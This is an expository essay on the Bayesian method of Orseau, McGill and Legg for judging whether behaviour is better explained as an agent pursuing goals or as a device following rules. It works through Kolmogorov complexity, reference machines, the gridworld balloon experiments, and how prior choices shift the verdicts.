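# Agent or Device: Bayesian Comparison of Explanations and Its Dependence on the Reference Machine

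## What is being compared, and what a reference machine is

People commonly explain what a system does, whether it is a falling stone, an animal or a computer program, in two ways. They can state a rule that leads from what happens to the system to what it does next, or they can name a goal and work out what something pursuing that goal would do. For a thermostat, the rule could be "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" and the goal could be "keep the room near the setting". Both explanations predict the same switching.

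*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes how an observer can use a record of a system's inputs and outputs to calculate the probability that the system is an agent and the probability that it is a device. A *device* here is an explanation that gives the outputs directly as a function of past inputs and outputs. An *agent* is an explanation that derives the outputs from a utility function (a numerical score for how things go), which the system pursues with some rate of error. Because both terms refer to explanations, the same thermostat can have both an agent explanation and a device explanation.

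The comparison starts by giving simpler explanations more weight. Simplicity has to be measured relative to something, and in the most general version of the method that is a particular computer or programming language, called the *reference machine*. Using a different machine may change the measurements, and therefore which explanation the comparison favors.

### Two stances toward one machine

The idea behind the calculation comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asked in *Intentional Systems* (1971) how a person playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. From the *physical stance*, she would start with the actual state of the hardware and trace the effects of her own move through the circuits to the computer's reply. This would work in principle, but nobody would do it. From the *design stance*, she would follow the computer's program, assuming that every part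 functions as its designers intended. From the *intentional stance*, she would work out which move is best, given the goals and rules of chess and the information the computer has, and expect the computer to make that move. Dennett thought that even the designers of the best chess programs of 1971 could no longer predict their moves from the program, so the intentional stance was an opponent's best hope of predicting them.

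On this account, a thing is an intentional system only relative to someone who is trying to predict it. The definition does not require that the computer "really" has beliefs and desires. The same person can, without contradiction, take the intentional stance when playing against the computer and the physical stance when repairing it.

Orseau and colleagues leave out the design stance and define formal counterparts of the other two, the device for the physical stance and the agent for the intentional stance. Their definition of a device is broader than a description in terms of physics. Any function from past inputs and outputs to the next output counts, so a listing of the chess program would presumably qualify.

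They begin with three informal cases. Saying that a stone falls because it wants to reach the ground leaves its parabolic path unexplained, while Newton's laws give the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its rule and its goal are about equally simple. The third case is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which can play at a high level by reacting to the current position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes six words. That phrase is short because English already has the word "Go". In a language without the word, the description would first have to explain the board, the captures and the scoring.

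### Bayes' rule, odds and bits

Bayes' rule tells an observer how to revise the probabilities of competing hypotheses when data come in. With two hypotheses it is easiest to state in *odds*, the ratio of one probability to the other:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before seeing the data, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The *Bayes factor* is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. In *Bayesian Updating*, Orloff and Bloom (2022) give the example of a test for a disease that affects 0.5% of people. The test comes out positive for 99% of people who have the disease and 2% of those who do not. The prior odds of disease are about 1 to 199. A positive result is strong evidence, with a Bayes factor of 0.99/0.02, or about 50, but the posterior odds are still only about 1 to 4, so the patient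 is probably healthy.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. In base 2 the unit is the *bit*. One bit doubles or halves the odds, and ten bits correspond to odds of roughly a thousand to one. The patient starts at −7.6 bits, the test adds 5.6, and she ends at −2. In base e the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, recalls that Alan Turing used logarithmic units in his wartime codebreaking, and that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had already called the log of the Bayes factor the "weight of evidence" in 1878. Good estimated that the smallest change in evidence human intuition can notice is about a third of a bit, or even half that.

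The *margin* of a verdict between agent and device is the absolute value of the log posterior odds, so a margin of zero is a tie.

Bayes' rule takes the prior odds as given. In the disease example, they came from public health records, but there are no records of how often systems in general are agents with a particular goal. Description length is a way to set the prior odds without such records.

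### Turing machines and description length

A *Turing machine* is an idealised computer, which Turing introduced in 1936. It has a tape of unlimited length, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time and can move to the neighbouring symbol, and a finite table of rules. Most Turing machines do one job, but a *universal* one can imitate any other by reading a coded description of that machine from its tape and carrying out that machine's steps. An ordinary laptop is a universal machine apart from its limited memory, and so is a programming language together with the software that runs it. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, note that there are infinitely many universal machines, because there are infinitely many ways to code a machine as a string of symbols. The reference machine is the universal machine an observer picks for measuring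 lengths.

The *description length* of a string x on a universal machine U, also known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x:

K_U(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand 9s with a thousand random digits. A one-line loop prints the 9s, but a program for the random digits has to contain the digits themselves, which takes about 3,300 bits. The definition extends to anything a string can encode, so a rule, a probability distribution and a utility function all have description lengths.

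No algorithm computes K. Hutter (2006) explains in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* that one can only approach it from above, because any program for x proves that K_U(x) is at most that program's length, but there is no general way to rule out a shorter one.

Each program of length ℓ gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so every extra bit halves the weight. To serve as prior probabilities, the weights must not add up to more than 1. Kraft's inequality guarantees this if no program is the beginning of another. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) illustrates the inequality with the four codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, whose weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 and add up to exactly 1.

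These weights put simplicity and evidence on the same scale. An explanation ten bits longer than its rival starts ten bits behind in log odds. To become equally probable, it must make the observed behaviour about a thousand times more probable than the rival does.

### The invariance theorem

All this depends on the choice of U, and the standard defence of the choice is a theorem that Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found independently in the 1960s. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

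|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The constant c depends on the two machines but not on x. To see why, let p be the shortest program for x on V, and let U run an interpreter for V's language. The same interpreter works for every x. Followed by p, it prints x on U, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the interpreter's length. An interpreter for U's language on V gives the same bound with the machines swapped, so c need be no larger than the length of the longer interpreter. The smallest c that works for a given pair of machines is their *translation constant*, the most that switching between them can change any description length.

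An example in Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) shows where the constant comes from. Dennett prints 900 dots as a row of black and white bars with some random specks, and readers see the bars at once. The same dots written in hexadecimal (base 16) look like noise to a human reader. But a program that turns the hexadecimal back into dots is short, and it doesn't need to be any longer for nine million dots than for nine hundred.

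The theorem puts no limit on the size of translation constants. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, quote Kolmogorov's 1965 guess that "reasonable" machines would agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, which would make the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* well defined for practical purposes. Hutter is far more permissive, counting a constant of 100 as reasonable and "maybe even" 2^30, which is over a billion bits and many times the length of *War and Peace*.

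Even the modest figure is large relative to a short string. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) warns that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice, with a very great effect on short strings. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) shows how to make it large. If some random-looking string needs a program about as long as itself in one language, we can define a second language that is identical except that one very short program prints that string. The second language is still universal, and the string is simple in it.

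Rathmanner and Hutter regard such machines as pathological, which seems right for a machine built around the answer. They propose to admit only "natural" machines, those with a short interpreter on some agreed standard machine, but they acknowledge that "natural" has no rigorous definition and that there is no agreement on the standard. A short string can also have different complexities in two languages even if nobody designed either language to favor a particular answer.

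### One string in two languages

This example uses the string 0110 and two small languages, A and B, with the same four instructions. Each language uses the codewords from Kraft's inequality above, and a program ends when four symbols are on the tape.

| Instruction | Codeword in A | Codeword in B |
|---|---|---|
| Write 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Write 1 | 110 | 110 |
| Negate: append a copy of everything so far, with 0s and 1s exchanged | 0 | 111 |
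| Mirror: append a copy of everything so far, in reverse order | 111 | 0 |

One description of the string is "write 0, negate, negate", which produces 0, then 01, then 0110. Another is "write 0, write 1, mirror", which also produces 0110. In language A, the negating description takes 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 bits and the mirroring one takes 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. In language B, the negating description takes 8 bits and the mirroring one takes 6. Both descriptions are shorter than spelling the string out, which takes 10 bits in either language.

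So an observer who uses A starts with odds of 16 to 1 for negation, and an observer who uses B starts with odds of 4 to 1 for mirroring. Both descriptions print the string exactly, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. But the two descriptions predict different continuations. If the process applies its last instruction again, negation adds 1001 and mirroring adds 0110.

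Neither language is universal, and a gap of a few bits is tiny, but universal machines also differ in which operations take few bits to express. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing an encoding scheme. Hutter accepts that predictions can therefore be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical interpreter.

### Terminal and instrumental goals

An observer who settles on an agent explanation still has to say which goal or goals the system has. An agent pursues a *terminal* goal for its own sake and an *instrumental* goal because it serves another goal. Suppose a woman goes to a cash machine every Friday and then takes the bus, which accepts only cash, to see her mother. In this example, seeing her mother is a terminal goal and getting cash is an instrumental one. Dennett described the same structure when he spoke of a chess computer's "goals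 and subgoals", or placed a mouse's desire for the cheese under a more general desire to eat.

A neighbour who has watched only ordinary Fridays could also suppose that the woman has two terminal goals, one of which is having cash for its own sake. Both explanations fit every Friday so far. On the day the bus starts to take cards, the explanation with one terminal goal predicts that she will walk past the cash machine, while the one with two predicts that she will stop. Her choice on that day is a *diagnostic decision*, an observed choice to which two competing explanations assign different probabilities. Until the neighbour observes such a decision, any preference for one explanation over the other comes from the prior.

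### The question

For any two single explanations, the log posterior odds in bits are the log of the Bayes factor plus the difference between the two description lengths. The behaviour determines the Bayes factor, which is the same on every machine, but the description lengths depend on the machine. The prior also depends on how probability is divided between agents and devices. Orseau and colleagues give each half, whereas giving agents a prior probability of one in a thousand would shift the log odds about ten bits toward the device in every comparison.

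Rathmanner and Hutter reply to such worries that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, because predictions cease to depend on it as the data grow. That result is about predicting the next symbol, which is a different question from whether a system is an agent or a device. Any actual record of behaviour is also finite, and the evidence it supplies can be measured in bits, as can the translation constant between two machines. The question is whether an observer who reaches a verdict on finite data, with one reference machine and prior, would reach the same verdict with another machine and prior. This applies to comparisons of agent with device, of one goal with another, and of one terminal goal with several.

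## How behaviour is scored as agent or device

The comparison needs a record of behaviour in which, at each time step, a system receives one input and returns one output. Orseau and colleagues assume that the observer already knows where the system ends and its surroundings begin, and that there are finitely many possible inputs and outputs. An explanation has to assign a probability to the recorded outputs given the inputs. It does not have to predict the inputs, which come from the surroundings.

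The probability of any long record is tiny, so it is easier to work with the *negative log likelihood*. If an explanation gave probability p to an output that then occurred, the negative log likelihood of that output is −ln p nats. This is 0 for an output that the explanation predicted with certainty, and ln 4, or 1.39 nats, for one to which it gave a probability of 1/4. The values for successive outputs are added together, and a lower total means a better prediction of the record.

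### The device mixture

Each device gives a probability for every possible next output. The observer does not know in advance which device to test, so she starts with a whole list of them and gives each device d a prior weight w_d. The weights add up to 1. The *device mixture* is the weighted average of the predictions of everything on the list:

M_d(outputs | inputs) = Σ_d w_d × d(outputs | inputs)

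Suppose the system is a lamp and the list has two devices with weight 1/2 each. One is always on, and the other is on or off at random with equal probability. If the lamp is on three times in a row, the always-on device gave this a probability of 1 and the random device gave it 1/8. The mixture therefore gave it 9/16. By Bayes' rule, the always-on device then has a probability of 8/9, and the mixture's prediction that the lamp will be on next time rises from 3/4 to 17/18. The mixture shifts toward whichever devices have predicted well, without the observer having to pick one.

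The mixture also never does much worse than the best device on the list. Its probability for the record is a sum that includes w_d × d(outputs | inputs) for that device, so its negative log probability is at most the device's own plus ln(1/w_d). For the lamp, the difference is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however long the record is.

The observer chooses what goes on the list. The most general version of the method includes every device that a computer could run, weighted by description length. The experiments below use a much smaller list.

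### The agent mixture

An agent explanation has more parts. One is a model of the environment, which gives the probability of each possible next input after the system has acted. The model may be accurate, or it may represent an agent that is unsure about its surroundings and learns about them by Bayes' rule. Another part is the utility function u, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the history at every step. Together they determine the *value* of an action, which is the utility the agent can expect from that action and everything after it:

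V(history, action) = expected value of [ u(new history) + γ × V(new history, next action) ]

The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later utility count for less. With γ = 0.9 and a utility of 1 for reaching a target three moves away, heading straight for the target has a value of 0.9², or 0.81. If the agent first steps in the wrong direction, it needs five moves in all, and the value falls to 0.9⁴, or 0.66.

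The *planner* is the procedure that turns a utility function into actions. Orseau and colleagues use a planner that makes mistakes at some rate ε. It works out the value of every available action, then with probability 1 − ε takes the best one, choosing at random among ties, and with probability ε takes one of the others at random. If the planner never erred, it would be useless for scoring real behaviour, because a single suboptimal action would have probability zero and rule out the goal for good. The rule differs slightly from the standard "ε-greedy" rule in machine learning, where the random choice can also land on a best action. Excluding the best actions from the random choice makes the next step solvable on paper.

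That step deals with the fact that the observer does not know ε. She averages over all values from 0 to 1 with equal weight, and the average has an exact formula. Let A be the number of possible actions, T the number of steps, T⁺ the number of steps on which the system took a best action, and k the number of actions that tied for best at a given step. The probability of the record for a goal u is then the product of

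- 1/k for every step with a best action,
- 1/(A − k) for every step with any other action, and
- 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, T⁺)] for the whole record, where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ steps out of T.

For example, suppose a system makes ten moves, each time choosing among four directions, one of which is best. If all ten moves are best, their probability under the goal is 1/11, which is a negative log probability of 2.4 nats. If one is a mistake, the probability is 1/11 × 1/10 × 1/3 = 1/330, or 5.8 nats. Blind guessing, which gives each direction a probability of 1/4, comes to 13.9 nats. One mistake therefore makes the moves thirty times less probable, but the goal still explains them well.

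The averaging includes values of ε close to 1, which describe an "agent" that almost always avoids the best action. When one of four actions is best, a system that chooses uniformly at random has an ε of 3/4, and any higher value means systematic avoidance. A system that always moves away from a target therefore gives some support to the explanation that it is pursuing that target very badly. The support is weak because the explanation's probability is still spread over the three other directions.

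The *agent mixture* M_g averages these probabilities over all the utility functions on the observer's list, weighting each by its prior. If the list is short, the weights can be equal. The general version again uses description lengths. Methods for *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers what an agent wants from what it does, usually return the goal that fits best. Orseau and colleagues instead want the total probability of the record over all goals, to compare it with the record's probability under the device mixture.

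### From two mixtures to one probability

The last step gives each mixture a prior probability of 1/2. Bayes' rule then yields

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

With equal priors, the log posterior odds are the difference between the log marginal likelihoods of the agent and device hypotheses, and the margin is the size of that difference. A margin of 3 nats means odds of 20 to 1, and 10 nats means about 22,000 to 1. The same calculation gives any single device or goal a posterior probability equal to its share of the total.

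The two probabilities add up to 1 because the method assumes that every record comes from one mixture or the other. If both predict a record badly, the one that predicts it slightly better can still get a high probability.

Other researchers have formalised Dennett's stances without comparing explanations in this way. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with interpreting it as a rational agent with beliefs and a goal. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the true state.) This check doesn't require comparing predictions, but it does require a model of the system's internal workings, whereas the 2018 method of Orseau and colleagues needs only its behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) points out that attempts to tell agents from non-agents empirically presuppose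 well-defined classes of each. In the 2018 method, those classes are the two lists, which the observer has to supply.

### What each side has to encode

The stone, the thermostat and AlphaGo's policy network show where the costs fall in practice.

For a thrown stone, the device is Newton's law of gravity with the stone's starting position and speed, a short description that predicts the whole path. The agent explanation starts from a utility function that rewards being on the ground. An agent free to choose its path would then go straight down, but a real stone moves sideways throughout and may also move upward. If the observer treats these differences as error, the agent explanation makes the observed path very improbable. She can instead change the goal so that it rewards reaching the ground along a particular parabola, but the goal then contains the same law as the device, and the agent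 explanation is longer than the device explanation without predicting any better.

The thermostat's rule and goal are about equally simple, but the planner also needs an environment model in which heating warms the room, since otherwise it would have no reason to turn the heating on. The agent mixture puts prior weights only on utility functions, so this model's complexity doesn't lower the agent explanation's prior weight. If an observer did count that complexity, the thermostat would look more like a device. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, notes that the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different sensors and outputs. The rule would stay the same, but the agent explanation would need a new environment model for each use.

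AlphaGo's policy network already has the form of a device, since it takes a board position and returns a probability for every legal move. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe a network of 13 layers, and the layer sizes they give add up to about 3.9 million weights. Suppose, generously, that one bit per weight is enough to write the network down. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, so even a perfect prediction saves only about 8 bits per move compared with blind guessing. The observer would have to watch nearly half a million moves, or some 6,500 games, before the list of weights could repay its own length. (A shorter program for the same network may exist, but nobody has an obvious candidate.)

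The goal of winning at Go is far shorter, but it scores well only if the planner can turn it into good predictions. Exact planning would mean searching something like 250^150 possible sequences of moves, which Silver and colleagues call infeasible. So nobody can calculate the probability that the formal definition assigns to AlphaGo's moves, and an observer would have to use a weaker planner instead. The network also makes mistakes. Without any search, its strongest version won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program of good amateur strength. The 2018 method treats a mistake as a random pick from all the inferior moves, but a strong player's mistakes tend to be moves that look reasonable.

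A goal can still help predict behaviour without singling out one move. Dennett observes that in a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the legal moves have any merit. Silver and colleagues put the number of legal moves at about 35. Narrowing 35 moves to six saves about 2.5 bits per move, or roughly 100 bits over the forty moves that one player makes in a game. An explanation in terms of winning could therefore outscore a blind guess very quickly, even if it rarely predicted the exact move.

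The stone's repaired goal has a more general version. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that every deterministic behaviour is the only optimal behaviour for some combination of goal and environment. Their proof uses an environment in which any departure from the observed behaviour makes success impossible, so an agent that believed it was there would have to act exactly as the system does. A utility function that rewards exactly the observed behaviour is a *contrived goal*. McGregor and colleagues present the result as a challenge that the 2018 method, which McGregor co-authored, has to overcome, because it means that an observer cannot recognise optimal agents as a class by their behaviour.

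Dennett had made a similar point about a lectern. We can correctly predict that it will not move by saying that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, but we already knew it would not move and chose the belief and desire to fit.

In the Bayesian comparison, a contrived goal that contains the whole rule has no advantage in the prior over the corresponding device, because it takes about as many bits as the rule itself. A goal such as "win at Go" has an advantage because it is much shorter than the network. McGregor and colleagues also doubt that contrived goals are useful explanations of real agents, though their framework cannot rank one attribution above another. Using length to rule out contrived goals is only as reliable as the measure of length, however. The 2018 experiments avoid this problem by allowing only four goals.

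### Four balloons and a triangle

Orseau and colleagues tested the method in a *gridworld*, a simulated maze of square cells. A yellow triangle can move up, down, left or right unless a wall is in the way, and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) have fixed positions. The experimenters chose the triangle's paths themselves, so there was no hidden truth about whether it "was" an agent. They tested whether the method's verdict on each path matched what one would expect.

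The agent mixture has four goals, one per balloon, each with a weight of 1/4. Each goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching its balloon and 0 for everything else, so the best actions are those that start a shortest route to that balloon. The calculation requires the value of every action in every cell, so it requires a complete map of the maze.

A device uses much less information than an agent. It reacts only to its last action and to what is in the next cell in that direction, which can be a wall, an empty space or one of the four balloons. With four possible last actions and six kinds of cell, there are 24 *contexts*. A deterministic device is a table with one action for each context, so there are 4^24, or about 10^14, such devices. One, for example, keeps going in the same direction until it faces a wall and then turns left.

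The devices in the mixture can also make errors. In each context, a device has some fixed set of probabilities for the four actions, and the mixture averages over all such sets with equal weight. This again has an exact formula. If the triangle has been in a context n times and took the four actions a, b, c and d times, that context contributes the factor

3! × a! × b! × c! × d! / (n + 3)!

Under this formula, the predicted probability of an action is the number of times the triangle has taken it in this context, plus one, divided by the number of earlier visits to that context plus four. On the first visit, every action has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle goes left, the probability of left on the next visit is 2/5, then 3/6, 4/7 and so on as long as it keeps going left.

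The prior comes entirely from the choice of 24 contexts and four goals and from the equal weights. No part of this set-up involves a reference machine or a description length.

### What the paths cost

Orseau and colleagues report these costs in nats. The odds follow from the margins.

| Path | Device mixture | Agent mixture | Margin | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | 19.40 | 270 million to 1 for device |
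| Turning at walls | 26.09 | 43.33 | 17.24 | 31 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 6.85 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 11.49 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 2.47 | 12 to 1 for device |

They also scored a path that changes targets midway, for which they had to extend the agent mixture.

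The circle's score can be checked by hand. The circle has 25 steps and the triangle always turns the same way, so it cycles through four contexts and takes the same action every time it returns to one. Three contexts come up six times each and the fourth comes up seven times. Six visits with the same action have a probability of 3! × 6!/9!, or 1/84, and seven have a probability of 1/120. The total negative log probability is therefore 3 × ln 84 + ln 120, or 18.08 nats. The published figure is 18.01, but the published margin of 19.40 equals 37.48 − 18.08, so 18.01 is probably a mistake.

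Encoding the circle with the mixture over 10^14 tables takes only about 18 nats, whereas picking out a single table would take 48 bits, or 33 nats. This is because the circle involves only four of the 24 entries, and every table with the right four entries predicts it equally well. If the mixture contained only error-free tables with equal weights, encoding the circle would take 4 × ln 4, or 5.5 nats. The other 12.5 nats are needed because the mixture also allows for devices that behave partly at random.

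Blind guessing would score 34.7 nats on the same 25 steps, which is better than the agent mixture's 37.48. Most of the devices' margin over the agent mixture comes from how well they predict the circle, and about 3 nats come from the four goals not predicting it at all.

Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that it is tempting to say the triangle on the wall-following path "wants to avoid walls", but they think this impression of agency fades once one has the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". The scores don't fully test this, because avoiding walls is not one of the four goals. The margin of 17.24 nats shows only that the rule predicts the path far better than a wish to reach a balloon does.

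The direct route to the magenta balloon has the smallest margin of the four paths with a clear pattern, because a direct route is mostly straight and "keep going" is a simple rule for a device too. This result also depends on the equal prior. If agents had a prior probability of one in a thousand, a penalty of 6.91 nats, the result would have been close to a tie, while the odds for the slow route to the blue balloon would still be nearly 100 to 1 in favor of the agent.

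The slower route gives the stronger verdict, which is surprising at first. The triangle takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. A bump into a wall wastes one step and a move away from the balloon wastes two, so the triangle made between 15 and 30 mistakes, an error rate of 23% to 45%. Orseau and colleagues attribute the verdict to the difficulty of reaching this balloon, which makes up for the poor route. The device formula suggests why difficulty matters. A device has the same action probabilities each time a context recurs, but a long route through a maze requires different turns in places that look alike from one cell away. Blind guessing would give a loss of 91.5 nats here. The devices reduce this by 8 nats and the agents by more than 19, even with the mistakes. The record is also long, so a modest advantage per step adds up. A large margin therefore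 does not show that the system pursues its goal efficiently.

For the random path, Orseau and colleagues also publish how often the triangle took each action in each context over 99 moves. The device formula gives exactly 141.64 nats for these counts. Some rows contain accidental patterns. For example, the triangle went right all four times it had just moved up and faced a wall. The device mixture gains about 2 nats on those moves by learning this pattern, but it loses more than that elsewhere. The best-fitting error rate for the agents is around 0.6, about what random moves would produce when there is sometimes one best direction and sometimes two.

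Both mixtures predict the random path worse than blind guessing, which would have had a log loss of about 138 nats. The posterior probability that the triangle is a device is still 92%. An observer who saw only that percentage might think she had learned something about how the triangle works, but a third hypothesis, that it moves at random, would have had a higher posterior probability than either of the others if it had been included with a similar prior.

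## How the lists of goals and mechanisms affect the verdict

The gridworld calculations use no reference machine, but they depend on a prior. Orseau and colleagues had to decide which goals to list, what a device could react to, how often agents make mistakes, and how to divide the initial probability between the two classes. Readers can calculate from the published scores how much each decision shifts the log odds. None of the changes below reverses the verdict on the circling triangle, but several small ones reverse the verdict on the random path.

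### How many goals to list

On the direct route to the magenta balloon, the agent mixture is ahead by 6.85 nats, with a weight of 1/4 on each of four goals. Suppose the observer adds goals that predict this path so badly that they contribute nothing. With N equally weighted goals, the agent mixture gives the path only 4/N of its earlier probability, so the agent's lead becomes

6.85 − ln(N/4)

This reaches zero when N is 4 × e^6.85, or about 3,780. With a longer list of goals, the verdict is "device", even though the triangle has made the same moves and the magenta goal predicts them equally well. For the slow route to the blue balloon, which has a margin of 11.49 nats, the verdict would change at about 390,000 goals.

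In practice some of the new goals would predict the path well. Reaching a cell next to the magenta balloon, for example, takes almost the same moves as reaching the balloon. If one goal in twenty predicted the path as well as the magenta goal does, those goals would keep a combined weight of 1/20 however long the list became. The agent mixture's log loss would then level off at about 12.9 nats, still 5.2 below the device mixture's. The verdict depends on the share of good predictors in the list rather than the list's length, and it changes only if that share is below about one in 3,780.

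That share depends on how the observer counts goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that methods of this kind assume goals can be enumerated, even though any goal can be specified more finely. Winning a tennis match, winning it by some margin and winning it within some number of minutes could count as one goal or three. If an observer split "reach the magenta balloon" into ten versions that all predict the same moves, and gave each of the resulting 13 goals equal weight, the agent's lead would grow by 1.1 nats even though nothing about the triangle had changed.

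Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a mouse whose every move ends in the same black hole, so moving at random "collects" the black hole as well as any other strategy. A goal like this, which makes all actions equally good, gives the same predictions as blind guessing, and blind guessing predicts the random path better than either mixture does. Suppose the observer adds such a goal as a fifth, with weight 1/5. No action counts as a mistake under this goal, so the error rate has no effect. The moves contribute about 138 nats and the weight adds 1.6. The total of about 140 is below the device mixture's 141.64, so the randomly moving triangle is now classified as an agent, with a goal that makes it indifferent to what happens.

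### Why longer lists cost anything

For a given maze, each mixture's probabilities for all the sequences of moves the triangle could make add up to 1. Ten moves in four directions allow about a million sequences. A class that can explain many of them has to divide its probability among them, and its score depends only on the probability it gave to the sequence the triangle took. A Bayesian comparison therefore penalizes a class for assigning probability to data that did not occur.

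An observer could avoid the penalty by using the best goal on the list instead of the average. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) does this. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is based on the utility function and level of competence that best predict a system's choices. The score is how much better they predict those choices than a uniformly random policy does. In the paper's example, a mouse chooses between left and right and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting prediction beats chance by 0.19 nats per choice, compared with 0.69 for a mouse that always goes toward the cheese. Adding goals to the list can never lower the score, and adding thousands of useless ones would leave it unchanged.

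But a long list of goals also offers more chances of a lucky match. If the triangle moves at random, the chance that any given goal predicts its moves at least 1,000 times better than blind guessing is at most one in 1,000. With 3,780 goals on the list, a match that good need not be surprising. Averaging compensates for the extra chances by dividing each goal's contribution by the length of the list. The measure of MacDermott and colleagues also serves a different purpose, because its baseline is random choice. A triangle that follows a simple rule can easily beat that baseline while looking goal-directed only by accident.

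### What a device can react to

Suppose devices could react to their position in the maze as well as to their last action and the cell in front of them. For any route that never requires two different actions in the same context, this larger class contains a table that predicts the route perfectly, so one might expect the class to score better.

Adding position to the device mixture's contexts would probably worsen its score on the slow route to the blue balloon. The mixture predicts well only when a context has come up before, and adding position makes most contexts new. If none recurred, the mixture would give every action a probability of 1/4, and its log loss would rise from 83.53 nats to 91.5, the same as blind guessing. The agent's margin would grow from about 11.5 to 19.5 nats because the observer had allowed for more capable devices. The mixture would include the table that predicts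 the route perfectly, but also an enormous number of tables that predict other routes. Position would make no difference for the circle, because the triangle always has the same last action when it returns to a given cell and so would still pass through four contexts.

Removing features can also affect the verdict. One can merge contexts and recalculate the score using the published action counts for the random path. The agent mixture's score stays at 144.11 nats however the contexts are merged.

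| What devices can react to | Device mixture (nats) | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 141.17 | 19 to 1 for device |
| The cell in front | 143.95 | 1.2 to 1 for device |
| The last action | 145.79 | 5 to 1 for agent |
| Both, as published | 141.64 | 12 to 1 for device |

All four sets of features are reasonable, and the triangle's moves were unrelated to any of them. An observer who can't choose could average over the four sets with equal weights, which gives a total of 142.02 nats and odds of 8 to 1 for the device. The total for such an average is at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, higher than the total for its best set, which limits the effect of choosing features badly. Someone still has to decide which sets to include in the average.

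### How consistent devices are

The equal weighting of action probabilities within a context is one member of a family called *Dirichlet priors*. With parameter a, the predicted probability of an action is

(times taken in this context + a) / (visits to this context + 4a)

The published method uses a = 1. A smaller a favors devices that nearly always do the same thing in the same context, and 1/2 is a common alternative. If the triangle takes the same action six times in a row, the predictions with a = 1/2 are 1/4, 1/2, 5/8, 7/10, 3/4 and 11/14. Their product is about 0.032, compared with 1/84, or 0.012, under the published prior. This raises the device mixture's log probability by almost exactly 1 nat in that context.

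The change would lower the circle's device cost from 18.08 to 13.95 nats and widen an already large margin. For the direct route to the magenta balloon, Orseau and colleagues give only the total device cost of 18.16 nats, which is close to the cost of four contexts with six identical actions each. If that were the actual pattern, the change would shrink the agent's lead from 6.85 nats to a little under 3. About 70 goals would then be enough to flip the verdict, instead of 3,780, so the change and a longer list of goals could together overturn a verdict that survives each of them alone.

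On the random path, the smaller value of a makes the device mixture fit worse, because it moves prior weight away from the mixed behaviour that the triangle shows. The mixture's negative log probability for the published counts rises from 141.64 to 146.55 nats. The agent mixture stays at 144.11, so the verdict changes from 92% device to 92% agent. It would be hard to argue that either value of a is correct for a yellow triangle.

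### Errors and changes of mind

The agent mixture has a similar setting, which gives equal weight to all error rates from 0 to 1. An observer might instead think that anything worth calling an agent errs at most one time in ten, and spread her prior evenly between 0 and 0.1. Ten flawless moves, each with one best action, would then have a probability of 0.62 instead of 1/11, which raises the mixture's log probability by 1.9 nats.

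The stricter prior would weaken the case for an agent on the slow route to the blue balloon, which contains at least 15 mistakes in 66 moves. With exactly 15 mistakes, the prior would lower the agent mixture's log score by about 5 nats. With 20, the reduction would be about 11 nats, nearly the whole margin of 11.49.

The verdict depends on what kind of mistakes a method assumes the agent makes, as well as how often. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) compares several methods on the same moves by an agent that collects keys and unlocks doors to reach one of three gems. The agent takes a first key, appears to ignore a second, unlocks a door, and then turns back for the second key. A method that assumes mistakes in planning favors the yellow gem at first and switches to the blue one when the agent turns back. A method that assumes mistakes in acting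 changes its estimate much more gradually, because the agent might have wandered back by accident. A method based on the lengths of plans gives the blue gem a very low probability for part of the route, because every plan that includes the detour is much longer than the best one.

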